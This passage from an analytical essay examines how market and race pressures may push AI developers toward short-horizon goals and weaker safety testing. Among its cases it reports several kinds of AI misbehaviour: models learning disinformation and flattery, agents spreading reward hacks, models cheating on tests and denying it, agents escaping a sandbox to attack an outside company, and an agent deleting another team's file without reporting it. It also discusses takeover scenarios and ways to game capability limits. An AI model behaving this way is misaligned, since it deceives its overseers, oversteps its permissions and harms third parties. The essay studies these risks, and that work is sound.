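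OpenAI was still private in early December. In June it had filed confidential papers for a listing but said it had not decided when to list, because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

The founders' votes and the trust make a hostile takeover of Anthropic practically impossible. But a listing increases other pressures, because Anthropic must publish quarterly results, analysts will forecast them, and employees will eventually be able to sell shares on any trading day. In the vesting study by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, chief executives cut investment when they became free to sell. The founders' pledge could have a similar effect if charities sell the donated shares quickly, since the value of the gifts would then depend on the current share price.

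Anthropic faced some of this pressure before its shares were publicly traded. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. Mowshowitz calls this growth disappointing and notes that estimates of the company's value on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent.

A listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue over the company's public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can bring such a case, so customers and members of the public who own no shares cannot. In a private company, the shareholders suing need at least 2 percent of the shares. At the $965 billion valuation that Kahn reports for May, 2 percent was worth about $19 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. But a shareholder could equally sue by claiming that directors had given profit too little weight.

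Anthropic also depends on people who supply money and computers. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. If Anthropic missed such a target, its founders would still have 50.1 percent of the votes but might have to raise the $30 billion elsewhere.

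## Would competition favor firms that aim AI at short-horizon measures?

Companies that buy AI have revenue targets, as Anthropic does, and must choose which numbers an AI system should improve. Some researchers who study AI risk expect competition to push these companies toward numbers that improve quickly, even when customers would benefit more from results that take longer and are harder to measure.

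### The argument, step by step

Suppose a broadband company has an AI system answer its help line. The argument then has four steps, each of which could fail.

1. AI is easiest to train on goals with fast, countable feedback. If the company rewards short calls, it can compare two ways of answering every day, or about 730 times in two years. If it rewards keeping customers for two years, it must wait that long for its first result. The difference matters less if an early sign, such as whether a customer has to call again within a week, reliably predicts who will stay.
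2. Companies that use AI this way gain revenue or funding sooner. Shorter calls reduce this quarter's costs, and investors may reward the saving. The gain disappears if customers notice the bad service at once, or if investors mark the shares down, as Tong and Zhang found they did after visible research cuts.
3. Other companies copy them or shrink. People who judge by short records can copy a policy that usually loses in the long run, as in the example of the careless firms. But a rival could keep its better help line and win over customers who can tell the difference, or a regulator could set a minimum standard for everyone.
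4. The measures drift away from what people want. The system may learn that the quickest way to end a call is to make the customer give up. Drift is a smaller problem if the measure is hard to fake, as at Safelite, or if the company keeps checking and revising it.

The argument is strongest where customers can't judge quality. But a cut in quality that customers never notice is not short-termism, as in the earlier broadband example.

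### Four versions

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argues that AI will widen an existing gap between goals we can measure and goals we can't. An AI system can try thousands of ways to persuade someone to vote for a candidate and see which work. Trial and error helps much less in working out whether the candidate deserves the vote. This argument doesn't depend on competition, since a government without rivals could use AI to reduce reported crime instead of actual crime.

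In the discussion below the post, Christiano said he thinks people will most likely avoid catastrophe, and that he was describing how they might fail if they don't. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, replied that such a partial failure would not last. He argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and undo problems such as click-maximizing on Facebook, while people who had lost the power to do this would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

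*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) gives competition a central role. In one of its stories, companies automate their management because it makes them faster and more profitable, and then trade mostly with other automated companies. They eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it and that people can't stop, even as it uses up resources they need to survive. No single company or AI system is to blame. One objection is that a company could automate just as fully, produce just as cheaply, and still spend its profits as its shareholders wish. This is a good answer to shareholders' concerns, but a weaker one to the concerns of people who own no shares and live near the companies' factories.

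In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection applies to AI systems themselves, because systems differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and some kinds spread more than others. He expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to favor systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. But people choose which systems to copy, so honesty could also spread if buyers value it and can detect it.

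Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), are more concerned with lost bargaining power than with bad measures. Companies and governments now serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers and taxpayers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after them, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Much then depends on whether people keep their votes and property, and whether these still give them any control.

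Most of the available evidence is about how AI pursues measurable goals, so it is more relevant to Christiano's version than to the others. Nobody has yet observed an economy that runs without people.

### Training models to please an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models learn from an audience's choices. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities. Each member read two versions, commented on them and picked one.

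El and Zou trained the two models on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the models' new texts for false claims and other harms. The table gives some results for text feedback.

| Task and harm | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Texts with the harm, before training | After training |
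|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior also increased in both models. Of the ten combinations of model and harm, only Llama's disinformation on social media decreased. The harms increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

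The abstract makes the results sound more dramatic than they are. The 188.6 percent increase in disinformation is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two different versions of Llama, the first trained without text feedback and the second with it. For elections, it pairs a gain from Llama with harms from Qwen.

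More frequent lying cannot explain most of the gain in sales. With text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of its contests, 5.9 points above an even split, while the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose by only about 0.3 points. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, those pitches would explain only about 0.3 points of the gain. A seller could therefore remove the false claims and probably keep most of the extra sales.

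But the seller may have little reason to bother. If each sale earns $10, the trained model brings in about $59 more per 100 contests and produces about a third of an extra false pitch, so each extra false pitch would have to cost the seller about $185 to cancel the gain.

It is also unclear whether competition caused the false claims. Qwen's sales barely rose after training, yet it misrepresented products more often. Perhaps the training itself made the models less accurate, regardless of which pitches the audience preferred. Training other models on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the two explanations.

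Human readers preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the original Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. However, neither the readers nor the simulated customers received a product. One trained model made up the claim that a watch case was made of silicone. In a real market, a buyer who found that it was made of something else could return the case and leave a bad review. The experiment therefore omits the main way competition might punish deception.

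### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models by scoring their answers on several signals, including whether they are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

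Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

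*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier account, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later promised to block releases over problems such as deception, even when user tests look good.

The OpenAI case is good evidence that a quick, countable signal can pull an AI system away from what its users need, and that a company may trust the signal over people who notice the problem. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* attributes the problem to heavier weight on user satisfaction, while OpenAI describes a combination of changes and does not say how much user ratings contributed.

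OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which also counts against the idea that competition prevents companies from reversing such changes. But this flattery was extreme enough for people to notice. A model that agreed with its users slightly too often might earn better ratings for years without causing a scandal.

### Choosing the best score

AI developers also compete on public rankings, which can attract customers and investors. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that a few developers could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

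A developer that tests several versions privately and publishes only the best score can gain even if all the versions are equally good. If luck gives each score a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ, so private testing also helps a developer find one that people actually prefer, as the ranking's operators pointed out in defending the practice.

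Developers can also train for the ranking. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data and raised its win rate on a similar test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its general knowledge did not improve. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer, so they had an interest in the outcome, but Meta's conduct supports their concern. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which ranked second, and the released version later ranked 32nd.

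The high ranking does not seem to have brought Meta lasting business. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that by September 2026 Llama had only 7 percent of US companies' spending on open models, according to a Chinese news report, Yue (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Buyers can try a model before they commit to it, and they would have learned more from trying this one than from its rank. But Llama may have lost business for many other reasons.

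### When a prediction becomes a quota

Patients recovering from a fall or a stroke have much less chance to try the service first. NaviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020, managed recovery care for people in private Medicare plans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with earlier ones to estimate how many days the patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation center.

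In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported on internal documents in which managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the algorithm's predictions, down from an earlier goal of 3 percent. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. If a case manager had 20 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, a 1 percent allowance would total 3.4 days, which a single patient who needed four more days could use up.

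A prediction of when a patient's care will end is useful because a nurse can see how the patient differs from it. Once staff have to match the prediction, it becomes less useful and looks more accurate than it is. If care ends on the predicted day, the algorithm will look right in the records, even when the patient went home too early.

UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. Questioning long stays is also legitimate, because traditional Medicare pays nursing homes by the day, which gives them a reason to keep patients too long. The private plans receive a fixed amount per member, which gives them a reason to end stays too early.

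A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurer refused 10.9 percent of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. These figures don't show how many refusals were wrong, or that the algorithm caused them. Families who sued the company allege that more than 90 percent of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, so the 90 percent figure is not an error rate for all refusals. The low rate of appeals matters more for the argument about competition, because an insurer faces little risk from mistakes that few patients challenge.

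The AI system in this case may have only made a prediction, as its makers designed it to do. The managers turned that prediction into a target, much as Wells Fargo's managers did with sales.

### Do others copy?

None of these cases shows that rivals copied the behavior or lost business because they refused to. Showing either would require following many companies over several years and knowing what each one had aimed its AI at, which companies seldom disclose.

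Experiments with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, show that a shortcut can spread quickly once others can see it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

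Rejecting the cheat did not prevent much cheating. Most agents copied a cheat that was labeled as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

Companies, unlike agents in a network, have lawyers and reputations, and a manager who sees a rival's trick rejected may well decide not to copy it. The results are more directly relevant to a company that runs many agents together. It could catch one agent cheating and reject its work, yet still find others using the same trick because they had seen it in the shared record.

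### Can better measurement solve the problem?

AI could also weaken the argument by measuring things that companies used to ignore. A manager can't listen to every call to a help line, but an AI system can read all the transcripts and judge whether each customer's problem was solved. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a sales bonus is dangerous because the bank can't measure how well its staff help customers. If it could, it could reward that as well as sales. As AI systems take on longer tasks, developers can also score a finished product instead of each small step, which brings the measure closer to what the buyer wants.

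Better measures are still proxies, and a capable system may find new ways to satisfy them. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that cheating may become a larger threat to evaluations as models improve. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute caught all five leading models it examined cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

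In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

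By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share of what companies spend on access to language models rose from 27 percent in 2025 to 31 percent in September 2026 despite this failure, which suggests that buyers don't punish visible failures heavily. But its share might have risen further without the attack, and buyers may have thought that a test gone wrong was weak evidence about the products they use.

### Do the market leaders' models cheat less?

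In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how AI models behave. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
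|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. They also lead the market. Menlo puts Anthropic's share of spending on access to models at 55 percent, OpenAI's at 31 percent and Google's at 9 percent. This seems to support the hope that competition rewards honest AI.

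Other measures of the market match less closely. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports a survey in which 33 percent of companies named OpenAI as their main platform for building agents, 24 percent named Google and 11 percent named Anthropic. Menlo Ventures also has a stake in the result, since its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* appears under a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing "from your partners".

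Even a perfect match would be weak evidence that buyers reward honesty. Both surveys took place before Gray Swan published its results and before OpenAI released the model that now does best. Buyers could have learned about cheating from experience, but they may have just picked the most capable models. Developers with more revenue can also spend more on training their models not to cheat, so success in the market could lead to honesty instead of resulting from it.

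The comparison also covers very few companies, and models from the same company differ widely, with Google's scoring from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Individual scores are imprecise too. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private tests to developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. The ranking changes on other tests, with Google's newest models among the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions.

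Poor results for the leaders would not have proved the opposite either, because buyers might have chosen those models for price or speed despite the cheating.

The test also leaves out what a company chooses to ask its AI to do, which is the choice that matters most to the argument about competition. An agent that never cheats could still follow the broadband company's instructions and keep every call under three minutes.

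## Does the race among AI developers shorten horizons further?

AI developers also give themselves instructions, such as how long to test a model before releasing it, while rivals are close behind. This rivalry is an AI race if developers expect a large advantage from being first or ahead.

### What a race adds to competition

Suppose a prize worth $100 billion goes to whichever developer first releases a certain kind of system. One developer is ready now, but its system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost it the prize, so releasing now is worth $90 billion on average. Three more months of tests would remove the risk, but the developer thinks a rival has a 5 percent chance each month of finishing first. The developer would then have an 86 percent chance of still being ahead after three months, so waiting is worth only $86 billion on average, and the developer releases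 now.

In an ordinary market, a company that arrives three months late usually still gets some of the business, but here it gets nothing. The disaster would also hurt people outside the company. If those people would lose $1 trillion, the tests would save them $100 billion on average and cost the developer $4 billion, but the developer has no self-interested reason to consider their losses.

The decision also depends on the developer's guess about its rival. If it put the rival's chance at 2 percent a month, waiting would be worth $94 billion and the developer would run the tests. A developer that overestimates its rivals may therefore skip tests that would have been worth running.

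A race can cut the time developers spend on safety even if their managers and investors are perfectly patient. Given what the developer believes, releasing now is worth more to it than waiting, so an early release is not short-termism in the usual sense.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

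A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's system works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the other teams. If *e* is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and expects 0.50. But if one of them lowers its safety to 0.82, its chance of winning rises to two-thirds and its expected payoff to 0.54. Its rival has the same temptation. With *n* teams, a small cut in safety of size *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

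*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or when *s* reaches 1, if the formula gives more than that. The two teams therefore settle at a safety of 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but the winner now causes a disaster half the time, so each expects only 0.25. As in Xiong's model of managers' pay, each side does the best it can against the other, and both end up worse off.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows its own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

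| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, because a team that doesn't much mind losing has little reason to gamble. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. At a *µ* of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

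Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, since a team that finds out it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, safety depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can win by cutting its own to just below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it loses, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can keep without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. If full precautions would take six months and the leader is three months ahead, Δ is 0.5. The leader then takes half of the precautions at an enmity of 1 and all of them at 0.5.

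The model leaves out customers and regulators. The race also happens only once, so no team can build a reputation for care or punish a rival for carelessness. The model is more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk than for estimating how large the risk is.

### When restraint pays

Developers can sometimes escape the race by cooperating. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make this easier. To illustrate, suppose two developers get 10 each if both are careful and 2 each if neither is. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and its rival gets 8. A developer then does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful too.

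Askell and colleagues call this belief trust. The other conditions change how much trust a developer needs. If both being careful were worth 14 (a larger shared upside), 25 percent trust would be enough. If both being careless were worth only 1 (a worse shared downside), or if being careful alone still brought 1 (lower exposure), the developer would need 33 percent. But if being careless alone were worth 12, no amount of trust would make care worthwhile. Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, such as that rivals' interests conflict more than they do.

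Another way to reduce the advantage of winning is a windfall clause, a promise to give away much of any extremely large profit from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a promise to the Armstrong model. A company that signs gives up part of the profit it would make by winning, but it may still gain because its rivals also become less willing to take risks.

Researchers disagree about whether fear of a disaster will restrain the race by itself. In the Armstrong model it should, because teams take more care when "enmity" is lower. Enmity is the loss from being beaten by a safe rival divided by the loss from a disaster. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing to a safe rival 2 and a disaster −10. Enmity is then 8/20, or 0.4. If the disaster were −70, enmity would fall to 0.1 and teams would take more care. Yet in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*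 (2025), the players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". That can happen if a rival is sure to release an equally dangerous system anyway. The disaster is then just as likely whether or not one developer waits, so its size does not affect the decision.

The main question is therefore whether one side's restraint changes what the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it does, because racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that accounts for this reaction may find that racing is against its own interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

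### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Developers' conduct gives the pessimists some support. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, after allowing about six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made testing more efficient. That may be true, and shorter tests are not always worse, but automation does little to catch dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

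The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its riskiest models need. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even with those conditions, the clause makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on how the least careful developer behaves.

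Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The company later made a similar point about a pause by a single developer: "It would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

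This argument is coherent, and the race models would lead us to expect it. It is also convenient for the company making it, since any developer could use it at any time. A promise to pause is most valuable when rivals are close behind, but a company that followed this reasoning would abandon the promise at that point.

### Developers that slowed down anyway

The following months are harder to reconcile with a simple race. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026) gives the pause's length as two weeks, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to its agents' attack on Hugging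 Face in July and to early signs that its upcoming Astra model might cross the company's highest threshold for hacking ability.

OpenAI stopped again on September 20, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company says it came "at a real competitive cost", Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

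In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches its developers' intentions. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 Anthropic staff are moving to safety work.

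OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than Anthropic's delay. Both pauses followed containment failures, and another attack on an outside company could have led to lawsuits against OpenAI and driven away customers. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the developer that skips precautions bears the risk, and in such a race self-interest can justify caution. Anthropic's delay did not follow such a failure, though protecting a model from theft also protects the company's lead.

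Still, a developer that believed every week was decisive would not have chosen to delay for six weeks. Either the advantage of being first is smaller than it is in the models, or these companies care about more than winning. But the delays were short, and Amodei still calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

The US government has also tried to get developers to coordinate. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Audits could create some of the trust that Askell and colleagues consider important, because a company could check whether its rivals are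 taking precautions instead of relying on their word. But the accord is voluntary and includes no Chinese developers, so a signatory can still argue that other developers are racing.

### Choosing a measure for a shared limit

A shared limit on AI development needs a number that every developer can measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He suggests that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed perplexity as a shared measure eight days later.

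Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. At a log-perplexity of 0.70, a model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a typical probability of about 50 percent. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68 on OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, a developer's log-perplexity would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks.

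In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

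Developers under a limit would move effort away from the stage that counted against them, the reverse of the bank employee in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, who moved hers toward the task that the bank counted. They would also have a reason to cheat by looking worse than they are, unlike a manager with an earnings target, who wants to look better.

A developer would not find it hard to make a model look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but there are probably subtler ones. A developer could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once the perplexity limit was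 lifted or broken.

Even honest developers may get log-perplexity figures that are not comparable. Suppose two equally good models each give the next word a probability of one in four. A model that treats the word as one token has a log-perplexity of 1.39, while a model that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one-half, has a log-perplexity of 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing the figures directly would make Anthropic's models seem much closer to any limit. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to object, although its objections may be right. Measuring per character instead of per token would remove this distortion.

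Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal. They think even a flawed limit would gain time if an outside body enforced and revised it, and that developers could add limits on other kinds of progress later. That is a reasonable defense of a first step, but OpenAI has not proposed where to set the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

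Competitors can also learn from published perplexity figures how capable a developer's models are, as Pachocki acknowledges. In the Armstrong model, such openness can raise or lower the risk. Developers already know their own results, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns of the table. At a *µ* of 1, publication doesn't change the risk for two bitter rivals, but lowers it from 56 to 42 percent for two milder ones. At a *µ* of 2, it raises the risk for bitter rivals from 33 to 42 percent.

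### Rivals, investors or governments?

Developers and critics often describe several pressures as one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) blames "commercial incentives" for a possible race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticizes leaving the decision about pace to Amodei, describes a race for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Anthropic is winning it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

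The remedy depends on where the pressure comes from. An agreement among developers could relieve pressure from rivals but would do less about shareholders who want faster growth. Protecting founders from shareholders would not stop a competitor from releasing first. Neither remedy would help much if a government wanted the most capable system before another country had it.

Companies' stated reasons are a poor guide to which pressure matters most, because a company looks better blaming a reckless rival than blaming its investors. When Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, it had just raised $30 billion and was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Anthropic emphasized rivals in its explanation, but all three pressures were present that month.

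The timing of decisions would be better evidence. If rivals matter most, developers should shorten their tests when a competitor unexpectedly announces a model, and lengthen them when a competitor stumbles. If investors matter most, tests should be shorter before funding rounds, quarterly results and the dates when employees can sell shares, much as companies invested less when shares vested in the study by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen. If governments matter most, American developers should react more to a strong Chinese model than to an equally strong American one, and those with large defense contracts should react most.

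Because OpenAI is still private, researchers could use Anthropic's stock market listing to check whether testing times at the two companies diverge after November 2026. But with only two companies, one unusual model could decide the result, and Anthropic chose when to list, so the timing was not random.

Any of these tests would need dated records of how long developers test their models and how they divide their computing power, and most developers keep those records secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides some of this information, covering how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic expects these numbers to change if developers coordinate on slowing down, and such a change would be evidence that rivals had been influencing its choices.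 It has published only a snapshot so far, so researchers would need the same figures from several developers, over a period when some of the pressures changed and others did not.
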